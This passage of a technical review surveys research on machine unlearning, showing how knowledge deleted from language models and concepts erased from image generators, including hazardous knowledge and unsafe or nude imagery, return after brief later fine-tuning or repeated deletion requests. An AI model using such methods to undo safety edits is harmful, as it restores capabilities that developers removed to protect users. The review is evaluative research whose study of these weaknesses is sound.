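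Yoon and colleagues found evidence for this account. During unlearning, they tracked the model's loss separately on the stock phrasing and on the names. The loss on the phrasing rose faster, probably because the same words recur in many of the deleted answers and each repetition lowers their probability again. In a more direct test, they supplied the opening and let the unlearned model continue. Without any further training, it gave the correct name about 90% of the time, however long the unlearning had lasted.

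They also compared the gradients that different datasets produce in the unlearned model. Questions of the same form as the deleted ones produced gradients in nearly the same direction as the deleted questions did, which is the overlap that the kernel account of relearning requires. In their comparison of unlearned models, the standard edit left a ROUGE score of only 0.10 on the authors the model was supposed to remember, so later training on those authors had many errors to correct.

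Questions of the same form might restore knowledge only because they prepare the model for the test. To check this, Yoon and colleagues had the model unlearn a passage of running text from a scientific review of two enzymes. They then compared training on nonsense sentences modelled on the passage with training on nonsense questions modelled on the test questions. The sentences restored the deleted information almost completely after about 24 steps, and the questions restored much less. Resemblance to the deleted text therefore mattered more than resemblance to the test. However, the nonsense sentences named one of the enzymes and kept some of the passage's vocabulary, so they shared part of its topic as well as its form.

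Training a model to refuse was the least durable of the unlearning methods tested. Models trained to say "I don't know" instead of the names they were meant to forget stopped giving those names sooner than models unlearned by gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO). But a few steps of training on questions of the same form brought nearly all the names back. Refusal training changes how the answer begins but does little to remove the name from the model.

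### Paraphrasing the forget set

If most of the edit affects repeated phrasing, varying the phrasing should make more of the edit affect the names. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each deleted question differently. The question about the author from Kuwait City, for example, became a remark about someone born there who later became a known author, followed by "do you know who it was?" They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another, then ran the same unlearning method on the new questions. In their published examples, the answers keep the original wording.

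After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased set, the later training that had revived names before no longer revived any. When given the opening of the answer, which had also helped before, the model gave the right name in 30% of cases after 25 unlearning steps and in none after that. This second result is the stronger evidence because it tests for the name without relying on the model to produce the phrasing.

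The edit also took fewer steps, so it did less damage to the model's other knowledge. The model's combined score on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after standard unlearning. Its score on real authors rose from 0.40 to 0.49, and its score on general facts hardly changed. Paraphrases from Llama-3-8B worked almost as well as those from GPT-4o, a much larger model.

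The test of later training was not an entirely fair comparison, though, because the later data kept the old question form, which closely resembles the original forget set (0.45) but not the paraphrased one (0.22). A stricter test would train the model on questions about other authors that imitate the paraphrases. TOFU also suits the remedy unusually well, because its questions follow a few patterns and each answer centres on a single name. In a deleted novel or news archive, the wording itself is often what needs to be removed, so it is less clear what a paraphrase should preserve.

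### How the model first learned the facts

Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may not return in the same way as knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 on random birth years for invented people. They then repeated their experiment, retraining the unlearned model on most of the birth years and testing it on the rest.

The recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, compared with at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining. A model that had never learned the birth years reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% probably means that little or no knowledge returned. The rate stayed high with RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes, which some edits can reverse. They warn that tests on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more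 durable than it would be in practice.

The test can detect fine-tuned facts, so the low rates do not mean that it misses them in general. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning only on the second half. The knowledge therefore had to be in the layers that unlearning left untouched. Accuracy on the deleted birthdays was 98% after fine-tuning and 35% after unlearning, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

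The passage from *Order of the Phoenix* and the author names in TOFU were also learned through fine-tuning, and both came back readily and in large part. Deeb and Roger used one dataset of invented facts, and their experiments differ from the others in model, method and strength of edit. The safest reading is that fine-tuned facts are sometimes easier to remove, so success in removing them does not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

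### Returning knowledge or a returning ability to answer

Unlearning often makes a model worse at answering questions in general. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) describes this problem on MUSE, a benchmark in which models must unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter books. MUSE separately scores how well a model recites the deleted text and how well it answers questions about it. One version of Klochkov's method lowered the question-answering score while appearing to preserve the model's usefulness, as measured by MUSE. But the model's MMLU score also fell, so part of the apparent forgetting may have been a loss of general ability.

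Ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer questions, could reverse such a loss. The score on deleted news articles would then rise even though the training data contained no news. Suppose unlearning lowers accuracy from 60% to 35% on questions about the deleted articles and from 60% to 50% on questions about articles the model was meant to keep. If instruction tuning then raises both by ten points, the simplest explanation is that the model has become better at answering questions in general.

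That explanation does not show that the unlearning method worked. A model that regains the ability to answer still needs some knowledge to answer correctly. A retrained reference model would improve on questions that allow a good guess, but not on those that depend on a detail from the text. Any improvement in the unlearned model beyond the reference model's is leakage, whether later training restored the facts themselves or only the ability to express them.

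Yoon and colleagues took the base version of Llama-2-7b, which knew the Harry Potter books from pretraining, and made it unlearn fan discussions and trivia about them. They then trained it on questions and answers about other fiction, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday. Its scores on ten Harry Potter questions rose substantially, sometimes above their level before unlearning. Training on prose about Harry had little effect, even though the prose contained full or partial answers to five of the questions.

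Yoon and colleagues take this as further evidence that form matters more than topic. It also suggests that the unlearned model had trouble answering questions of this type at all, since it could not use answers in its own training data. Recovered knowledge may not fully explain a score above the original level. The base model had no instruction tuning, so practice with questions and answers could have improved its replies even without unlearning. Training the original model on the same data would show how much of the rise came from practice, but Yoon and colleagues do not report that comparison.

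*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reversible from irreversible forgetting by comparing a model's activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. It measures how far the main directions of variation in the activations have moved, and whether inputs that produced similar activations still do. It also uses Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. When forgetting was reversible, the model's outputs had collapsed but much of its internal structure remained. Irreversible forgetting involved deeper internal changes, which tend to damage the model's other abilities too.

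An owner can use these measurements to detect a shallow edit before any later training, but not to establish that a particular fact is still in the model. A model retrained without a small forget set would probably resemble the original on most inputs, so successful unlearning should also produce a close resemblance.

### What the scores count

How much unlearned knowledge appears to return can depend heavily on the format of the test. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU, then tested it in two ways. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions had fallen from 51.8% to 30.9% with unlearning, and fine-tuning raised it to 48.1%, recovering 83% of the loss. GPT-4 also rated the model's written answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating had fallen from 5.92 to 1.89, and fine-tuning raised it only to 2.24, recovering 9% of the loss. Most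 of the written answers just repeated a single token.

Multiple-choice accuracy also includes guesses. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its accuracy is

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Under this assumption, the three accuracies mean that the model can identify the right answer without guessing on about 36%, 8% and 31% of the questions. Real models also rule out unlikely options, so even these figures may be too high. A multiple-choice test only requires a model to rank the right answer above three others, which is much easier than producing it. The test is therefore a poor predictor of how the model would answer a user, although it is good at detecting surviving traces of knowledge.

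Deeb and Roger used plain sentences to make their models unlearn facts, then fine-tuned and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. Dividing by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning corrects for part of the advantage of training in the test's format, but an unlearned model may gain more from that training because unlearning damaged it. The format still doesn't explain how the models recovered dates they could not have guessed. However, a recovery rate of 88% does not mean that 88% of the facts are available to anyone who asks.

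Exact matching errs in the opposite direction, because it counts near misses as failures. In one of Hu and colleagues' TOFU tests, the model failed for answering "The Whispering Heart" when the deleted title was "The Whisper of Hearts". A language model acting as judge can give credit for near misses, but it may also be too generous. Yoon and colleagues report that exact matching, a similarity measure and a judge model agreed almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99. Yet after 35 steps of training on questions of the same form, the model recovered 70% of the deleted names by exact matching and 100% according to the judge, even though the judge was instructed to reject partial answers. The methods agree on which later training data restore more knowledge, but their estimates of how much has returned can differ by 30 percentage points.

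## Image generators that regain erased concepts

Researchers have also looked for the return of unlearned knowledge in text-to-image models, because pictures are easier to judge than written answers. Anyone who knows an actor's face can see whether a model has drawn it. Developers of these models try to remove whole concepts, such as a celebrity, a type of object or a painter's style.

### What erasure changes in a generator

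A text-to-image diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to a training image, given the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image is left. The prompt guides every step through the model's cross-attention layers, which connect words to parts of the picture. Erasing a concept means changing the model's weights so that the concept's name no longer produces its picture. The edit may break only the link between the name and the picture, so the model can still draw the concept.

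Erasure methods differ in how they change the weights. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the network until it makes the same prediction for the concept's name as it does with no prompt, and SDD works similarly. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) uses a formula to calculate new cross-attention weights without training, so that the model treats the name as a broader term, such as "a celebrity" for a particular actor. MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) combines a formula with fine-tuning. SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most for the concept and fine-tune those. EraseDiff fine-tunes the network to forget the concept and keep its other abilities.

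### Training on other celebrities

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues applied these seven methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used open model. In separate tests, they erased 100 celebrities, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), the character Iron Man, and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned each model on other material from the same domain. After erasing the celebrities, for example, they used 250 generated images of ten other celebrities. Most runs lasted 1,000 steps and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's own weights fixed.

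Automatic detectors checked the new pictures for the erased concepts. A celebrity classifier identified the person, and CLIP, which matches images with text, identified the objects. Molmo, which answers questions about images, answered whether Iron Man was present and who was shown, and either answer could count as a return. A fourth model flagged unsafe images. The table gives the percentage of test pictures showing the erased concept before and after the later fine-tuning.

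| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 35.5 | 0 → 10.0 | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 0 → 36.7 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 0 → 13.3 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 0 → 10.0 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
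| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues call this return "concept resurgence". The clearest evidence is in the celebrity column. EraseDiff's model drew none of the erased celebrities at release, but after training on ten other people it drew them in 69% of the test pictures. Some of the small changes in the table mean little because there was little to return. SalUn had barely removed the objects, and neither SalUn nor UCE had removed much unsafe content. The Iron Man figures come from only five different prompts.

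The researchers describe the later images as seemingly unrelated to the erased concept, but the images' captions shared a form with the test prompts. One caption, "A portrait of [name]", was also a test prompt, and the character and object tests reused their captions in the same way. Shared form brought back deleted names in Yoon and colleagues' tests on language models, and it may have helped here too. The experiment does not show how much would return after training on other images, such as landscapes, with differently worded captions.

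Three of the methods were also tested on a newer model, Stable Diffusion v2.1. ESD's celebrity rate again rose steeply, from 29% to 93%, but Iron Man did not return at all.

Erased objects sometimes appeared for prompts that didn't mention them. One model that had unlearned automobiles and was then fine-tuned drew a car for the prompt "A photo of an airplane". Even in the worst case, this happened in only about 15 of 2,000 pictures where the model had not drawn an erased object before fine-tuning. A few of these cases may be harmless, since an ordinary photograph of an airplane can have a vehicle in the background.

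### What made concepts more likely to return

How readily concepts returned depended most on the erasure method. They returned readily after most of the methods based on fine-tuning, less after MACE and hardly at all after UCE. The test of UCE was also harder, because the researchers updated all of the model's weights during later training instead of using LoRA. When they repeated this test with five, ten or 100 erased celebrities, the average detection rate never exceeded 0.4%. The detector is wrong on almost 1% of celebrity pictures, so these rates give no clear sign that the concepts returned.

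Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE's erasure lasts because it redirects the concept's name directly to a broader term and changes only the cross-attention weights. Another possible reason is that UCE's formula keeps the outputs for other concepts close to their old values, so later training has little to repair. They did not test either explanation separately. In further experiments with ESD, they varied which weights the erasure changed. The cross-attention weights mattered most, and changing all the weights made the erasure only slightly more durable.

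Erasing more concepts at once made the return much stronger with ESD but had no noticeable effect with the other six methods. This comparison was not possible for fictional characters, because erasing more than one badly damaged the model's ability to draw the rest.

After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, longer fine-tuning and more images both increased how often they reappeared. But some reappeared even with few training steps or few images. The detection rate reached 12% after 20 steps with 250 images, and 16% after the full 1,000 steps with only 50 images. A developer therefore can't assume that a brief update is safe.

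### Keeping golf balls out of the new images

A picture can contain things that its caption does not mention. If a developer erases the concept of a golf ball and then trains the model on pictures of golf tees, the model could relearn what a golf ball looks like, because many of those pictures will probably show one. If the model then generated golf balls again, that would not show that the erasure had failed.

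George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, took steps to prevent this. For each erased concept, they asked GPT-4o for ten others, some closely related to it and some less so. For golf balls, these ranged from golf clubs and tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. GPT-4o also wrote 50 prompts for each of the ten, under instructions not to mention the erased concept, and Stable Diffusion 3 turned the prompts into pictures. Where a golf ball was likely to appear anyway, the researchers used a negative prompt to exclude it. They then discarded any picture in which a classifier detected the erased concept.

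This makes relearning from the new pictures a much less likely explanation, although a classifier can miss a small or blurred ball. Screening is harder for an artistic style. In the Van Gogh case, the later training included Impressionism and Expressionism, which share features with his work, and there is no clear boundary between a painting in his style and one that only resembles it.

*Unstable Unlearning* describes no similar screening. That probably matters little for celebrities, since portraits of ten other people are unlikely to show the erased ones. It matters more for objects, because a picture of an oak tree might include a bird. The paper also used generated training pictures but doesn't name the model that made them. If it was the original Stable Diffusion, the pictures would reflect how that model generates images, and training on them could make an edited copy more like the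 original again. George and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different generator.

*The Illusion of Unlearning* fine-tuned each erased version of Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the ten concepts one after another, making eight passes through each concept's 50 pictures. Classifiers then checked newly generated pictures for the erased concept. The table gives detection rates in percent for five of the methods, with a dash where the paper reports no result.

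| Model | Golf ball | Van Gogh | Brad Pitt | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before erasure | 98 | 98 | 68 | 95 |
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 8 → 44 | 3 → 54 | 24 → 73 |
| SalUn | 0 → 46 | 15 → 70 | – | – |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | – | 4 → 33 | 16 → 70 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | 31 → 53 | 4 → 24 | – |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | 0 → 13 | – | 0 → 61 |

(Receler erases a concept by adding small trained modules to the network.)

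Golf balls came back in about half of the pictures after erasure with ESD or SalUn, even though the researchers had screened golf balls out of the training data. Erasure with UCE again lasted better than erasure with ESD, but the rate at which Brad Pitt appeared still rose by 20 points, whereas the celebrities in the other study had hardly returned. The two studies used different detectors and different later training, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

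George and colleagues also report a "revival point", the number of new concepts a model has to learn before the erased one counts as revived. A concept counts as revived when the classifier finds it in at least 30% of the pictures and the pictures match their prompts almost as well as the original model's do, as measured by CLIP. For golf balls, ESD reached this point at the fourth concept and SalUn at the third. The CLIP requirement can hide a return. MACE counts as having resisted revival because its pictures never matched the prompts closely enough, but its nudity rate rose from 16% to 70%, which would matter more to someone worried about explicit images.

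The revival point also gives little evidence about which new concepts are most likely to bring back an erased one. *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes the training order in two incompatible ways, once as starting with the most distant concepts and once as starting with the closest. Even if the order were clear, each new concept adds more training, so the effect of similarity is mixed with the effect of additional training.

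### A lower bound based on overlap

Fazel and colleagues credit *Unstable Unlearning* with a lower bound on how much of an erased concept returns in diffusion models, based on the overlap between the concept and the new training. Suriyakumar and colleagues first posted the paper in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

The bound applies to a much simpler generator, in which a single matrix $W$ replaces the whole network. Adding random noise $\epsilon$ to an image $x_0$ gives

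$$x=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is close to 1 when there is little noise. The model predicts the noise as $Wx$. The erased concept is a set of directions $C$ in the space of images, and $P_C$ is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions. The proof assumes that erasure was perfect, meaning $P_CW=0$, so the model's output has no part in $C$. It also assumes that the gradients from later training span a set of directions $S$ that is not at right angles to $C$. The part of the training gradient that lies in $C$ then satisfies

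$$\|P_C\nabla_W L\|\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma},$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\gamma$ measures the smallest overlap between $S$ and $C$. If each consists of a single direction, $\gamma$ is meant to be the squared cosine of the angle between them. A second bound divides the right-hand side by $\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)$, where $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the new images within $C$. It concerns how far the weights move in the erased directions, and it is larger when the new images vary little there. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some return is inevitable whenever the overlap is not zero.

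The mathematics does not support so strong a conclusion. Their formal definition makes $\gamma$ the smallest eigenvalue of $P_SP_CP_S$, where $P_S$ keeps the part of a vector in $S$. This is zero unless $S$ and $C$ both fill the entire space, so the bound as written usually says only that the gradient is at least zero. Counting only directions inside $S$ would repair the definition. But under the same assumptions, the gradient can also be calculated exactly:

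$$P_C\nabla_W L=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,P_C.$$

This formula does not include the new images, so with one erased direction and $\alpha=0.5$, the gradient in that direction has size 1.41 whatever the model trains on. The repaired bound gives 0.71 for an overlap at 60 degrees and zero at a right angle. This bound is correct, but the overlap does not determine the gradient.

The gradient exists because random noise has a component in every direction, and the erased model has stopped predicting the component in $C$. Any further training teaches it to predict that component again, but this is not the same as learning to draw the concept. If the new images contain nothing in $C$, the model learns to treat everything there as noise and remove it. The simplified model also has no prompts, so it cannot represent an edit that breaks the link between a name and a picture.

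Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the linear case, and they did not test the bound on a real generator by measuring overlaps and comparing them with the detection rates. Their results with UCE make it doubtful that overlap alone is enough to bring erased concepts back. Portraits of ten celebrities surely overlap with portraits of 100 others, yet almost nothing returned. The kernel account, in which overlap matters only when there is also an error to correct, fits that result better.

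### Concepts assembled from permitted parts

Neither study compares its erased models with a generator retrained from scratch without the concept. The published rates therefore measure recovery but not how much of it is leakage, because the retrained generator might also be able to produce the concept.

Such a model could draw some concepts fairly well. A generator that has seen spheres, dimpled surfaces and golf courses might assemble a golf ball if the prompt supplied enough clues, and one of the test prompts asks for a "Close-up of golf ball dimples". The prompts for Van Gogh help even more. Nine of the 20 contain the word "swirling", and others ask for starry skies or sunflowers. A model could follow these descriptions and produce something that a classifier labels as his style without having seen his paintings. Before later training, the erased models mostly scored much lower on the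 same prompts, so the descriptions alone do not explain the rise. But training on Impressionism could have improved skills with brushwork and color that the erasure was not meant to remove.

With language models, researchers have avoided this problem by using invented authors or unrelated dates. The closest equivalent for images is a face, because a model can't infer what Jennifer Aniston looks like from the words "A portrait of Jennifer Aniston" or from pictures of ten other people. A generator trained without pictures of her might draw a plausible woman, but it would be unlikely to match her face. Most of the recovery in the celebrity tests is therefore probably leakage. This reasoning is weaker for automobiles, because the model kept its knowledge of trucks, and weaker still for styles and violence.

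Deliberate recovery is a different test, because Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, used a few images of the erased concept itself.

Shared parts also limit what an edit can achieve. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) measures this overlap with $\kappa$, the fraction of a concept's network activity that other concepts also use. If $\kappa$ is zero, a developer can in principle erase the concept without harming anything else. When concepts overlap, the paper derives a lower bound on the trade-off between making the erasure robust and preserving other concepts. An edit strong enough to stop a model from ever assembling a golf ball would probably also damage its pictures of other small white spheres. A model retrained without pictures of golf balls could still assemble one from shared parts, so an occasional golf ball from an edited model is not enough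 to show that the erasure failed.

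## Repeated deletion requests that revive earlier deletions

A service with many users is likely to receive deletion requests for as long as it runs. Developers usually handle each request by editing the latest version of the model. Each edit is further training, so it can bring back knowledge that earlier edits deleted, even if the developers never train the model on anything new.

*ICCU* (2026) proposes that the order of deletion requests should not affect a model's final behaviour, and that a new request should not undo earlier deletions or degrade the model's general ability.

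In the kernel account, deleting item B further suppresses an already deleted item A if their gradients point in similar directions, but revives A if they point in opposing directions. Classifiers are prone to such revivals because their classes compete. Gradient ascent on images of one class lowers that class's score and raises the scores of competing classes, which can include a class deleted earlier.

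Long sequences of deletion requests can undo a large share of the earlier deletions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted photographs of faces one at a time from an image generator. They counted a photograph as forgotten if the model's reconstruction of it scored below 0.7 for similarity to the original. With the EraseDiff method, 12% of the photographs initially forgotten had returned after 50 requests and 54% after 300. Across five existing methods, the share after 300 requests ranged from 8% to 54%.

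There is less evidence for language models. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) reports that models unlearned with KL-GA, a version of gradient ascent, tended to relearn previously deleted data over three successive requests. *ICU-Bench* (2026) found that private information could re-emerge in models that handle both text and images. But *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) deleted 400 TOFU examples in five rounds, and its method's scores on those examples stayed close to retraining's throughout.

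### Forgetting reversal and knowledge erosion

*Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (Park, Shin and Woo, 2026) measured two effects of repeated deletion in image classifiers. Forgetting reversal means that, after later deletions, a model again recognises samples it had forgotten. Knowledge erosion is a gradual loss of accuracy on the retain set.

After round $t$ of $T$, let $n_t$ be the model's accuracy on the data deleted in that round, $p_t$ its accuracy on everything deleted in earlier rounds, and $r_t$ its accuracy on the retain set. The two metrics average the changes from one round to the next:

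$$\text{reversal}=\frac{(p_2-n_1)+(p_3-n_2)+\cdots+(p_T-n_{T-1})}{T-1},$$

$$\text{erosion}=\frac{(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\cdots+(r_{T-1}-r_T)}{T-1}.$$

(The printed formula for reversal uses newly deleted data in both terms, but the accompanying text describes a comparison with earlier deletions.)

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 was made to forget three classes in each of three rounds. The first two columns of figures below give percentage accuracy on the first three classes. The last two give the metrics in percentage points, calculated from the published averages.

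| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | Reversal | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained each round | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| NegGrad | 16.3 | 68.8 | 50.4 | −0.2 |
| Boundary Shrink | 12.9 | 45.3 | 29.5 | 5.8 |
| SalUn | 1.3 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| SCRUB | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| SSD | 6.1 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 15.3 |
| Finetune | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 2.4 |
| SAFER | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

NegGrad uses gradient ascent on the deleted images alone. Boundary Shrink trains the network to give each deleted image the nearest wrong label, and SSD changes the weights that matter mainly to the deleted data. Park and colleagues propose SAFER.

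NegGrad had the largest reversal. Deleting three more classes raised accuracy on the first three from 16% to 69%. On a set of 100 people's faces, where each person is a class, accuracy on the earlier deletions rose from 36% to 92% with the same method. Networks retrained from scratch in each round stayed at 0%, so these rises look like leakage. But the retrained networks did not go through the later edits, which could matter for SalUn and Boundary Shrink because both methods give deleted images wrong labels. If those labels include classes deleted earlier, the edit itself trains the network to predict those classes again. SAFER avoids this by spreading its target labels over retained classes only.

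The erosion metric leaves out the damage done in the first round. Its middle terms cancel, leaving the accuracy after round 1 minus the accuracy after the last round, divided by $T-1$. NegGrad's erosion is close to zero, although after round 1 it was already 12 points less accurate on the retained classes than the retrained network.

Park and colleagues also tested requests that cut across classes. The network sorted faces into eight age groups, and each request removed 20 people. The remaining people still covered every age group, so networks retrained without the deleted people often predicted those people's age groups correctly, with average accuracies of 62% to 74%. SalUn's accuracy on the first 20 people was 21% just after their deletion. After the third round, it was 52% on the 40 people deleted in the first two rounds. That was still below the retrained network's 67%, so most of the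 rise reversed over-forgetting. SAFER finished at 79%, above the retrained network, but the retrained networks' accuracy on the first 20 people differed by 12 points between rounds 1 and 2, so a single gap of that size is weak evidence of leakage.

The reversal metric is also harder to interpret after the second round, because it then averages over several deleted groups. SCRUB's accuracy on earlier deletions rose from 77% to 87% between rounds 2 and 3, but its accuracy on the second group of people had been nearly 100% just after their deletion. Adding that group to the average is enough to explain the rise, even if no deleted knowledge returned.

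### Subtracting what a task taught

Some methods use task arithmetic, which represents learning a task as a change in the weights. An engineer fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the task, then subtracts the original weights $\theta_0$ from the new weights $\theta_t$. Adding this difference to a model strengthens the task, and subtracting it weakens the task. To delete the task, the engineer therefore uses

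$$\tau_t=-(\theta_t-\theta_0),\qquad \theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta_0+\lambda\tau_t,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit.

Deletions can conflict when they change the same weights. Suppose more training on frogs would raise one weight by 3, and more training on crabs would lower it by 1. Deletion reverses these changes, so deleting frogs lowers the weight by 3 and deleting crabs raises it by 1. If the engineer averages the two edits, the weight falls by only 1, a third of the change needed to delete frogs.

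In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to resolve such conflicts. Their method keeps the largest 30% of the changes in each edit and adds up the changes to each weight to find the dominant direction. It then discards the changes that go the other way and averages the rest. In the example, the sum is −2, so the method discards the increase of 1 and lowers the weight by the full 3.

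They tested this on CLIP by deleting five ImageNet classes in turn, and also deleted five classes from CIFAR-100. The table gives each class's accuracy, in percent, after its own deletion and after each later one.

| Deleted class and method | Original | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailed frog, plain averaging | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Tailed frog, CATA | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
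| Bed, CATA (larger CLIP model) | 90 | 0 | 26 | 24 | 25 | 4 |

With plain averaging, a quarter of the lost accuracy on frogs had returned by the last step. CATA prevented this, but in the larger model, accuracy on the "bed" class rose back to about 25% for three steps before falling again. A model released during those steps would have partly recovered the deleted class. Lin and colleagues measure persistence as the average difference between each class's accuracy when it was deleted and at the end, which misses such temporary recoveries. Their figures also match an average of absolute differences, which counts a further fall in accuracy the same as a rise.

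Dilution, as well as conflict, could explain the frogs' return. Plain averaging divides by the number of requests, so five edits to five separate sets of weights would each shrink to a fifth of their strength even without conflict. CATA divides only by the number of edits that changed a weight in the dominant direction, so it avoids this dilution too. Raising $\lambda$ also reduced the return, as expected if weak edits were part of the problem. Isolating the effect of conflict would require comparing CATA with a version that keeps opposing changes but divides only by the number of edits that changed each weight.

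The experiment did not compare the results with a model retrained without the deleted data, and deletions shifted the boundaries between classes. In the larger model, deleting tailed frogs raised accuracy on diamondbacks, a kind of rattlesnake, from 46% to 66% before diamondbacks were deleted. Such shifts could explain some of the returning accuracy.

### The claim that other pathways take over

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest a different cause in *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*. They argue that when an edit suppresses the parts of a network that produce an answer, other parts may take over the same computation and make the knowledge accessible again.

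The TFR-Net method leaves the weights of LLaMA-7B unchanged. Instead, it multiplies the outputs of selected channels (individual units within a layer) by numbers between 0 and 1. For each request, it uses activations and gradients to estimate which channels matter more to the deleted examples than to the retain set, then suppresses some of them. It gives priority to channels that keep scoring highly across requests, and partly restores suppressed channels that seem useful and safe.

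To look for evidence of rerouting, Wu and colleagues ranked the channels for each of 20 deletion requests, using eight examples per request. By requests 16 to 20, the channels that had ranked highest for the first request made up only a small share of the top group. Many of the channels that replaced them appeared in the top group for more than one request.

This turnover is weak evidence that computation moved. Each ranking used a different set of eight examples, and different questions can depend on different channels even in an unedited model. Ranking the channels for the same 20 requests in the original model would show how much turnover the examples cause by themselves. Wu and colleagues also did not switch off the newly prominent channels to see whether this removed answers to earlier requests. Because the weights were frozen, the remaining channels could not learn a new role and could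 only contribute more of what they already computed.

The accuracy figures don't show an overall return either. On all three tasks tested for forgetting, TFR-Net's accuracy was lower after the twentieth request than its average over four checkpoints. Each score covers a whole task, so it could miss the return of knowledge deleted by an early request. When the researchers removed the step that checks a channel's history before restoring it, final accuracy on these tasks rose by only two to four points on 100-question tests.

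### Repair, conflict or rerouting

Training on the retain set can't explain the largest reversals in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Those occurred with NegGrad and Boundary Shrink, which use only the images being deleted. Finetune trains only on the retain set, and its accuracy on the deleted classes stayed at 0%. However, Siddiqui and colleagues showed that retain-set training, which many unlearning methods do at every step, can restore deleted images after a single deletion.

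The difference probably comes from the labels. When a whole class is deleted, no image in the retain set carries its label, so further training keeps teaching the network to predict other labels. In Siddiqui and colleagues' test, 4,500 other airplanes remained, and training on them reinforced the correct label for the deleted ones. Repair is therefore a more plausible cause for deletions of individual records than for deletions of a whole class.

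Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, removed facts from small language models using a formula, with no repair training between edits. In Qwen2-0.5B, deleting the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris raised the loss on it from 0.05 to 8.91. Deleting a fact about the Colosseum and then one about insulin lowered that loss to 5.21 and then 4.85. The typical probability per token of the answer was 95% before the first deletion, about 0.01% after it, and 0.8% after the third, so the model was still very unlikely to give the answer. A second model showed a similar partial return, while the third had barely learned the fact to begin with. Each result comes from a single run, and the edits badly damaged unrelated facts in Qwen2-0.5B.

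These experiments show that deleted knowledge can partly return without repair training, but they don't show whether conflict or rerouting is the cause. CATA's averaging test comes closer to separating the two, because every edit in it was calculated from the original model. The model's knowledge of frogs returned when the engineer's formula gave the frog edit less weight or cancelled part of it, so the return can be explained without assuming that other pathways took over. No experiment here tests rerouting directly.

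The first edit can leave some deleted items more exposed than others, whatever the later edits do. Kim and colleagues searched among slightly altered versions of each deleted photograph for one that the model could still reconstruct easily. The more easily the model could do this just after deletion, the more closely its later outputs tended to resemble the photograph, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.53 across four methods. This link could arise from conflict, repair or rerouting, but a test right after deletion can still identify some of the items at risk.

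### What repeated deletion costs

Stronger edits can keep deleted knowledge from returning, but each one also risks damaging what the model should keep. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that a single deletion by gradient ascent had little effect on Llama-3-8B, but after 25 successive requests, accuracy had dropped sharply on both deleted and retained material. CATA's edits also lowered accuracy on the retained CIFAR-100 classes, from 75% to 51% over five deletions in the larger CLIP model.

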